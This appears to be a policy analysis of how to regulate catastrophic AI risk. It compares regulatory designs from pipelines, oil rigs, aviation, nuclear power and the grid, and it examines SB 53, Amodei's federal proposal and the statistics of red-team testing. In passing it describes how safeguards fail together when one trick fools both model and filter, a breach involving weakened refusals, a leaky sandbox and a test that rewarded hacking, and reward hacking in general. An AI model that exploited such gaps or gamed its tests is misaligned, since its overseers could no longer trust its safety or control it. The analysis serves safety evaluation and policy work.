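In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a cheap nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders. If underwriters expect an attack like this once in 2,000 years and estimate the loss at $20 billion, it adds $10 million a year to the expected loss from AI. An analyst who looked only at past accidents would leave that amount out.

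Separating the writers from the underwriters is a sensible precaution, because people who invent a disaster may start to believe in it. The separation could also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters can price a story in which several unlikely things have to go wrong more easily than a vague sense of doom.

Carpenter and colleagues support the method with a mathematical model in which analysts who ignore imagined catastrophes underestimate the risk. But the model measures their error against the scenario-based estimate, so the result means little unless the underwriters' estimates are roughly right. Nobody can check whether they are, because the events have not happened. The paper allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes they average out to zero. If all the underwriters share a mistaken belief about AI, adding scenarios will increase their confidence but not their accuracy.

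Detailed scenarios are also hard to price. An attack on those particular subway lines on one February morning is extremely unlikely, so the underwriters have to price a whole class of similar attacks. They must decide how wide the class is and avoid counting the same attack under two scenarios. Added details also tend to make a story more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out catastrophes nobody has imagined, and they worry that a long list of scenarios could make analysts overconfident. Their model also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. That is reasonable for an insurer whose policies have limits, but it excludes the fattest tails, the cases that troubled Weitzman.

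The scenarios may therefore be more useful than the prices. A regulator that doesn't believe the $10 million figure can still ask whether the developer in the subway scenario would have noticed the terrorist's requests, whom it would have called, and how quickly it could have cut off access.

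## Choosing between fixed rules, required outcomes and required risk management

Suppose a regulator wants the developer in the subway scenario to cut off the terrorist's access quickly. It could order every developer to install a particular kind of switch, set a time limit and let developers decide how to meet it, or require them to write and follow a plan for dealing with dangerous users. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Special Report 324, 2018) is a guide to this kind of choice. Its committee of engineers, lawyers and regulators studied pipelines and offshore oil. The American pipeline regulator helped pay for the study because it wanted advice on which rules to use.

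### Four kinds of rule

A rule can require a means (an action the firm must take) or an end (a result it must achieve). It can also address one cause of accidents, which the committee calls "micro", or the whole risk, which it calls "macro". Together, these two distinctions give four designs.

| Design | Example from pipelines | Sample duty for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (micro-means) | Apply a weak electric current to steel pipe to prevent corrosion | Encrypt the model's weights and have two employees approve any copy |
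| Outcome rule (micro-ends) | Keep the pressure below a maximum set by a formula | Be able to cut off any user within ten minutes |
| Management-based rule (macro-means) | Write and run a programme to prevent damage from digging | Analyse how the model could cause a catastrophe, write a plan to control the risks, and follow it |
| General duty (macro-ends) | Pay for the harm after a spill | Pay for the harm if the model causes a catastrophe |

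Management-based rules require a firm to run a certain kind of process, but not to show that accidents have fallen. For this reason, the committee considers it a mistake to call them "performance-based", as people often do because firms can choose their own methods. A developer could analyse its risks, follow its plan and still cause a catastrophe without breaking such a rule.

### When each design works

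A fixed rule works well when the regulator understands the cause of a failure and knows a reliable remedy. The National Academies found that American and Canadian regulators both order pipeline operators to install the same electrical protection against corrosion, which attacks steel pipes in much the same way everywhere. Protecting model weights from thieves is a fairly similar problem, because companies have been guarding valuable files for decades. But nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its developer, so a regulator that ordered a particular training method would be guessing.

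An outcome rule needs something the regulator can measure. For example, too much pressure can split an oil pipeline along its seam, so the American regulator supplies a formula for the maximum pressure, based on the steel and the thickness of the wall. A designer who wants to pump more oil can use stronger steel or a thicker wall. An AI regulator could time a shutdown, but it has no similar way to measure the chance of a catastrophe.

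Management-based rules are most useful when firms face different dangers. A pipeline under a suburb is at risk from different kinds of digging than one under a ploughed field. Every American pipeline operator must take part in a "call before you dig" system, which is a fixed rule, but each must also work out whether its own pipes need protective casings, patrols or a publicity campaign. Differences between frontier AI developers are less of a problem, because there are so few that a regulator could study each one, but their technology changes much faster than a pipeline.

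The regulator must also be able to enforce the rule. An inspector can quickly check whether a pipe has its protective current, but judging a company's risk analysis takes people who could have done the analysis themselves. The committee warns that management-based rules won't work as well as hoped if the regulator can't audit the plans or the firms can't write good ones. Frontier developers have the expertise to write good plans, but the state may not have enough to audit them, given how few staff California expected to need when it was drafting SB 53.

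### What happened with pipelines and oil rigs

Both industries relied mainly on fixed rules until disasters led regulators to add management-based ones. After a series of major pipeline failures, the American regulator kept its older rules but also required operators to set up programmes to find and repair defects wherever a rupture could seriously harm people or nature.

Offshore drilling followed about a decade later. American rules dealt with hazards one by one, while companies were drilling in deeper water with more complicated equipment. Officials proposed a broader management rule in 2006 but did not finish it until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Critics said the old rules had led companies to complete a checklist instead of looking for dangers. Operators must now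 identify the risks of their own operations, plan how to control them and update the plan.

Britain had acted sooner, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. British operators must argue in a written "safety case" that their installation is safe, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. The American rule does not require this approval. An AI law could follow either model. SB 53 is closer to the American one, because developers publish their plans without seeking approval.

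The committee could not show that any of these changes had prevented a disaster. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average and a new rule halves the rate. The chance of no disaster in the next 20 years rises from 37% to 61%, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the rule had worked. Ordinary accident figures don't help much either. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting managers were on board to praise the crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Near misses are more informative, but the committee doubts that they track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as legal targets.

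It also found that most claims about the merits of each design rest on anecdotes. The main argument for management-based rules is therefore theoretical. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that disasters in complex systems often begin when several small faults combine in a way nobody expected. The Hugging Face breach looks like an example, since it involved a model with weakened refusals, a leaky sandbox and a test that rewarded hacking. A regulator could now write a rule for each of these faults, but the next failure may have a different combination of causes.

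### The case for management-based AI rules

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based rules suit AI better than any other design. AI systems do very different jobs, they change quickly, and their developers know more about them than a regulator does. A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. If regulators banned developers from using data on race, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this.

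Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", which requires people at the firm to keep looking for dangers, testing the system and correcting it. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the human driver was allegedly watching television. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. They would still allow fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring chatbots to give a crisis line number to people who ask how to harm themselves.

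This argument is convincing for AI in general, which ranges from film recommendations to cancer screening, but less so for a law that covers perhaps a dozen developers and a short list of catastrophes. A regulator could study biological weapons and loss of control separately and write some specific rules for each. But developers would still know more than the regulator, and the technology would still change faster than the rules.

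Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which management-based rules reduced toxic pollution and food poisoning. These studies are useful because researchers can count the results, but that reliance on countable results means they provide little evidence about events that may never happen. Coglianese also served on the National Academies committee, so its report and his article with Crum are not independent endorsements.

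### How the current duties fit the scheme

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both combine a management-based core with a few fixed rules.

| Duty | Where it appears | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Management-based |
| Assess the risk from using models internally and send the state summaries | SB 53 | Management-based |
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | SB 53 | Fixed |
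| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | SB 53 | Fixed |
| Identify and analyse systemic risks, and decide whether they are acceptable | EU Code | Management-based |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | EU Code | Fixed |

The EU's version gives developers somewhat less freedom. Under the Code, they must usually bring in outside evaluators and must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Act itself contains a loose outcome rule, requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without giving a number. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

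### When developers write their own standard

The obvious objection to a management-based rule is that firms decide how safe to be. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' plans. Suppose a developer announced that it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. Yet the developer would probably comply with the law as long as it followed its plan.

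SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, so the developer's lawyers will want the plan to include only promises that are easy to keep. Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". There may be innocent reasons for having two documents, but the state can fine Anthropic only for breaking the SB 53 framework.

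Supporters reply that outsiders can check the plans. Coglianese and Crum accept that, without such checks, firms may just "go through the motions", and they suggest audits or, for riskier systems, having a regulator approve the plan. An audit solves this problem only if the auditor can say that the plan itself is too weak. If the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its plan, the developer with the 1 in 1,000 limit would pass.

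The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, provides for both kinds of check. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have annual audits of whether they followed their plans. The very largest would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether the plans were good enough. This second requirement would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

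### Standards set by the state

Kuang describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control. California's November proposal would move towards state control. According to Random Lengths News, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards that apply throughout training, development and release. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

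This would stop a developer from choosing its own acceptable level of risk, as long as the standards are specific. If the state wrote only that models must be "reasonably safe", the verifiers would in effect set the standard when they designed the tests. The proposal doesn't specify which of the four designs the standards should use. CalMatters reports that the state's standards would draw on national and international ones.

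California could start with fixed rules or outcome rules for precautions that engineers already understand, such as protecting model weights and keeping test systems off the internet. It could leave less familiar dangers to developers' own plans, but let a verifier reject bad plans. British offshore regulation is similar, with specific rules for common hazards and a safety case for the rest. The main danger of this approach is that the rules become outdated. A pipeline regulator can require the same protection against corrosion for decades, but a required defence against AI misuse might be useless in a year. The legislature should therefore let an agency update the details, so that each change doesn't need a new law.

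### Amodei's outline

On November 30, the head of Anthropic published his own proposal for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in some detail:

- Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
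- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block training or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer waits, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- An agency decides what safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and blocks models that lack them.

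The first principle is management-based, and the last could produce either fixed rules or outcome rules. Amodei would also keep the general duty. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. OpenAI took the opposite position on liability by backing a shield in Illinois.

The waiting period is a fixed rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help with research on later models, with an exception for safety work. If each model takes three months to build once the wait is over, extending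 the wait from 14 to 90 days would reduce the number of generations a year from about three and a half to two.

A regulator can easily count 90 days, but will find it harder to decide whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, or whether someone has used it to improve the next one. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so Anthropic would have to use an older model for much of its everyday programming and show that it had done so. Evaluators inside the company could check the logs. This fixed rule therefore depends on the same kind of close supervision that a management-based rule needs.

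Some critics want more than this. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, would ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Others worry about the government's power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air's summary mentions a "defined administrative process" for blocking a model, but a law would have to specify who can appeal and how quickly.

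### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its regulator or uses regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August he compared a proposed testing body to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic is accused of capture because it supports regulation.

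Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but a self-interested proposal can still be good. A more useful question is which companies each part of the proposal would hurt.

Sacks's best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. It would define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sacks says this is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At the computing prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Unless the bill also has a revenue threshold, such a company might have to pay for the same risk assessments as Anthropic. Congress could easily fix this by raising the threshold or exempting companies with little revenue. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's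 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

His point about queues is also somewhat persuasive, because Amodei's plan would let the government block models before release. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment requires a nine-month wait. Established AI companies could keep selling their older models while they waited, but a new competitor might run out of money. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to check every year whether there were enough assessors. Hot Air goes further and alleges that the assessors are effectively Anthropic's friends, but it relies mostly on guilt by association.

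Capture is a poor explanation for the waiting period. If the rule worked like Anthropic's own, it would apply first to whichever company had the most advanced model. Even Karpf, a critic, thought in September that Anthropic was winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Anthropic would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now. But slowing everyone down could help the leader keep its lead. Hot Air reproduces one post accusing Amodei of trying to stay ahead and another accusing him of making rivals wait for Anthropic to catch up.

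President Trump has complained that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition.

The objection about China applies more strongly to the waiting period than to SB 53's paperwork. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and an American law would not make Chinese companies wait. A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, since engineers could keep working with older models. But the delay would recur with each major advance, and Amodei is relying on chip export controls to stop China from using the time to catch up.

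## Setting a reliability target and testing whether it can be shown

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and insurers use reliability targets, which set the maximum permitted frequency of a given failure, such as one per billion hours of flight. Neither SB 53 nor Amodei's outline sets one for AI catastrophes. Legislators could easily write a target into an AI law, but someone would then have to show that a particular system meets it, which may be impossible for very rare failures.

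### Targets in other industries

| Field | Target | What it limits | How firms argue that they comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | Calculate from the failure rates of parts; follow a set process for software |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Severe damage to the reactor core | Model the sequences of faults that could cause a meltdown |
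| Nuclear power, Britain | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Risk of death | Similar models |
| Insurance, European Union | 1 in 200 per year | Losses larger than the insurer's capital | Use a standard formula or a model the regulator has approved |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the aviation and British nuclear figures with AI, where developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk.

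The aviation target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many. Engineers usually argue that a system meets the target by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

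This calculation leaves out software faults. Developers of aircraft software instead follow a standard called DO-178, which prescribes how to specify, write and check the code. The standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from how the software was developed because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software built to DO-178. That record depends on not counting cases where software met a dangerous specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, as its specification required.

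The nuclear record also suggests some caution about calculated failure rates. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This doesn't prove that American reactors miss their target of one per 10,000 reactor-years, because the designs differ. But the models used to estimate such rates can easily omit something, such as a tsunami that floods all the backup generators at once.

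The insurance target is far looser because an insurer's failure causes financial losses, which other insurers or the state can often cover. If 200 insurers each took exactly the permitted risk, we would expect about one a year to exhaust its capital.

### The once-in-a-century solar storm

A regulator can also specify an event that a system must be built to withstand, which engineers call the design basis. One example is TPL-007, the American rule on solar storms. A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through the ground into long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers or make the voltage collapse. In March 1989, a storm cut power to six million people in Quebec in about 90 seconds.

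In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. According to NERC's *Project 2013-03 Geomagnetic Disturbance Mitigation* (2016), FERC ordered NERC in May 2013 to write standards for solar storms (Order 779). NERC's board adopted a solar storm standard, TPL-007, in December 2014. FERC approved it in September 2016 in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016).

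Operators of the high-voltage grid must do four things:

1. Build a model of their network and of the currents a storm would drive through it.
2. Study, at least once every 60 months, whether the grid would survive the benchmark storm. NERC's *TPL-007-4*, a later version, requires them to study both peak and off-peak demand.
3. Check whether the transformers that would carry the largest currents would overheat.
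4. Write a plan to correct any weakness, by installing equipment or changing how they run the grid.

The first version set no deadlines for the repairs. According to a summary by the law firm Balch (2016), FERC told NERC to give operators one year to write a plan and two or four years to complete certain repairs.

The benchmark is a storm that NERC expects about once in 100 years. Its strength is 8 volts per kilometre at a reference location in the far north, and operators adjust this figure for their latitude and local rock type. A storm at least this strong has a 26% chance of occurring in any 30-year period, so the standard protects against a fairly likely event. An operator could comply fully and still lose transformers in a once-in-500-years storm.

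The main dispute about severity is over averaging. NERC derived its benchmark of 8 volts per kilometre from measurements averaged over wide areas, which is suitable for judging whether a whole region's voltage would collapse. But a transformer near a local peak could be exposed to a much stronger field. *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2020) calls the benchmark "technically unjustified" and criticises the averaging. FERC had already accepted part of this objection in 2016, when it told NERC not to rely solely on averaged data. Notes from a NERC drafting meeting (2017) put the once-in-a-century peak at a single observatory at 17 volts per kilometre. NERC eventually added a second benchmark of 12 volts per kilometre for local peaks. Experts who agreed to plan for a once-in-a-century storm still used figures that differed by about a factor of two.

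The choice of benchmark also affects the cost, because a stronger storm makes more equipment fail the study, and operators pay to fix only what fails. Utility trade associations asked FERC not to require repairs for local peaks until the industry had more experience with the first benchmark. FERC required these repairs anyway in November 2018, but allowed extensions (FERC 2018). If a benchmark storm would do $100 billion of damage and the repairs would prevent half of it, they would be worth $500 million a year. An operator might still object, since it pays for the repairs while its customers would suffer most of the harm from a blackout.

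A design basis gives engineers something definite to test. An AI regulator could base one on the Hugging Face breach and require developers to detect and stop 1,000 coordinated agents within an hour. NERC could use decades of magnetic measurements to estimate the severity of a once-in-a-century solar storm, but nobody has a similar record for AI. The regulator could therefore specify how severe the event is but not how often to expect it. A hostile user or system might also search for the weakest point in the defenses, which a solar storm doesn't do.

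### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. Its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does pass them all, we can rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence when that chance is at most 5%. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

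A hundred trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Showing that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, reaching that total would take a century.

AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can run many copies of a model at once, but they also serve far more requests. If people send a model a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 100 million means ten failures every day. Showing that rate takes 300 million trials that represent real use, with no failures. Developers could collect that many from about seven hours of ordinary traffic, but at the permitted rate, about three failures would reach the public in that time.

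Public safety benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur (2026) examined eight of them in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, supports only the claim that a model fails less than about once in 174 prompts. A model that failed on average once in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. A model that failed once in 100 would do so only 0.5% of the time, so these benchmarks are useful for detecting common failures.

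Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling, which seems too low for simple prompts. At one cent each, 300 million trials would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Grading the answers is the greater difficulty. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have to check 30,000 false alarms. If it misses half the harmful answers, the developer needs twice as many trials. Long tasks also cost far more. At $100 each, 300 million would cost $30 billion.

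The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Benchmark writers often produce many similar prompts from one template. If each template produces 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction makes AdvBench's 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. Kaur also compared prompts from AdvBench and a second benchmark to 9,089 real queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

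Developers' reports often leave out information readers need to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. Companies also count differently. One Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while a Google report on Gemini allows 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task.

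The risk from an AI agent depends partly on whether a failed attempt sends it back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where the agent has failed all ten tests of each stage. At 97.5% confidence, that record is consistent with an 8.8% chance of passing each stage per attempt. At that rate, an agent given 20 attempts would complete the task about 0.1% of the time if it had to start again after every failure, and about 9% of the time if it kept its progress. The same test record could therefore justify releasing one agent but not the other.

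### What software engineers found

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single computer would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

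Developers who fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward may still need an impractical amount of time to reach a strict reliability target. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, fixing six bugs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Programmers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

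Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident that it will run for a million hours, the tester would have to believe this almost as firmly before the test began. A good development process is not enough to justify that belief. Even if a company's last ten products all met the target, by the same kind of reasoning the next one has only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

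Using many copies of a product can reveal much more about its reliability, but only while the product stays the same. Bell telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But on January 15, 1990, a fault in a recent software update spread through AT&T's long-distance network and disrupted calls for about nine hours. AI developers change their products much more often than telephone companies did.

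Testing can take much less time for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases, and that simply following a standard may make them miss chances to reduce the risk. An emergency shutdown is a promising case because developers can rehearse it often and hope to use it rarely.

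### Adding more safeguards

If a developer cannot show that one safeguard is reliable enough, it can use several. Suppose three teams independently write the same program and the computer follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, at least two versions will be wrong in the same run about three times in a trillion runs.

However, programmers' mistakes aren't independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would by chance. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so programmers working separately may get them wrong in the same way.

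AI safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose a model refuses all but one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one request in a million will get through both. But if the filter misses 10% of the requests that fool the model, one in 10,000 will get through. Using a second copy of the model as the filter could be even worse, because a trick that works on one copy would probably work on the other. Extra safeguards are usually worth having, but a developer should measure how often they fail together before multiplying their failure rates.

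### Safety cases and STPA

A developer could also write a safety case, as British offshore operators do. It would divide its main safety claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting from explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that the model won't enable a major cyberattack. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills, or that it has them but monitoring would stop an attacker in time.

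A reviewer can challenge each step of the argument separately, which makes errors easier to find. But if the conclusion depends on all three of its claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the argument has only a 73% chance of holding. As in the earlier two-model example, even a small chance that a key claim is false can account for most of the estimated risk.

A safety case can also omit a danger altogether. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' published frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of finding hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and the car industry, provides one:

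1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they receive.
3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they should not, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these errors.

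For example, an engineer might block a suspicious user too late because the warning went to someone who was off duty. A test of the model's answers would not reveal this problem. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Hindsight may make the method look more effective than it is, but the pilot suggests that the analysis can take little staff time.

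System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) doesn't produce a probability, so it cannot show that a developer meets a reliability target, but it can identify which controls need their own targets.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment produces a numerical estimate of how likely a disaster is. Analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to the disaster, estimate how likely each step is, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the results. Nuclear engineers use this method to estimate how often a reactor core will melt.

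Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose that analysts examine a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could harm society. Since AI has no long record of failures, they ask for probability ranges, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, rather than exact figures. They acknowledge two serious differences from a power station. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in a way that isn't in the analysts' diagram.

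Giving each probability as a range is more honest than giving an exact figure, but the ranges widen quickly when multiplied. If a catastrophe requires three steps and the probability of each is uncertain by a factor of ten, the final estimate can vary by a factor of 1,000.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried the method on cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central figures imply that publicly releasing one of the strongest models of April 2026 would add roughly $67 billion a year to that cost. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to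 cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of its level under public release.

They chose many of these inputs themselves and present the results as illustrations. The $1 billion comparison is also inexact, because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident while their figure is a total for the year. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to give any number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more elaborate network of linked probabilities, but it also relies on experts' estimates. These models are therefore more useful for identifying which safeguard would reduce the risk most than for judging whether the total risk is acceptable.

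### Learning more from each test

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Under Kaur's assumptions, a developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Developers should therefore try their testers on a model they know to be dangerous and report how often the testers succeed, which Kaur says almost none do.

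Developers can also ask the same question many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The method could underestimate the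 failure rate if the original fails in ways that the altered model rarely does. Small changes in a question's wording also shifted the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question may not apply to a paraphrase.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, go further in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and predict failures they have not yet seen. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then use the ten highest estimates to project how high the worst would be in a larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, their method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

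These results are useful, but the largest projection tested was about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion daily queries is a millionfold projection. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their methods once a developer blocks the old ones. Finally, the forecasts are of harmful answers rather than catastrophes, and most people who receive a harmful answer will never hurt anyone.

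### Putting a number into AI law

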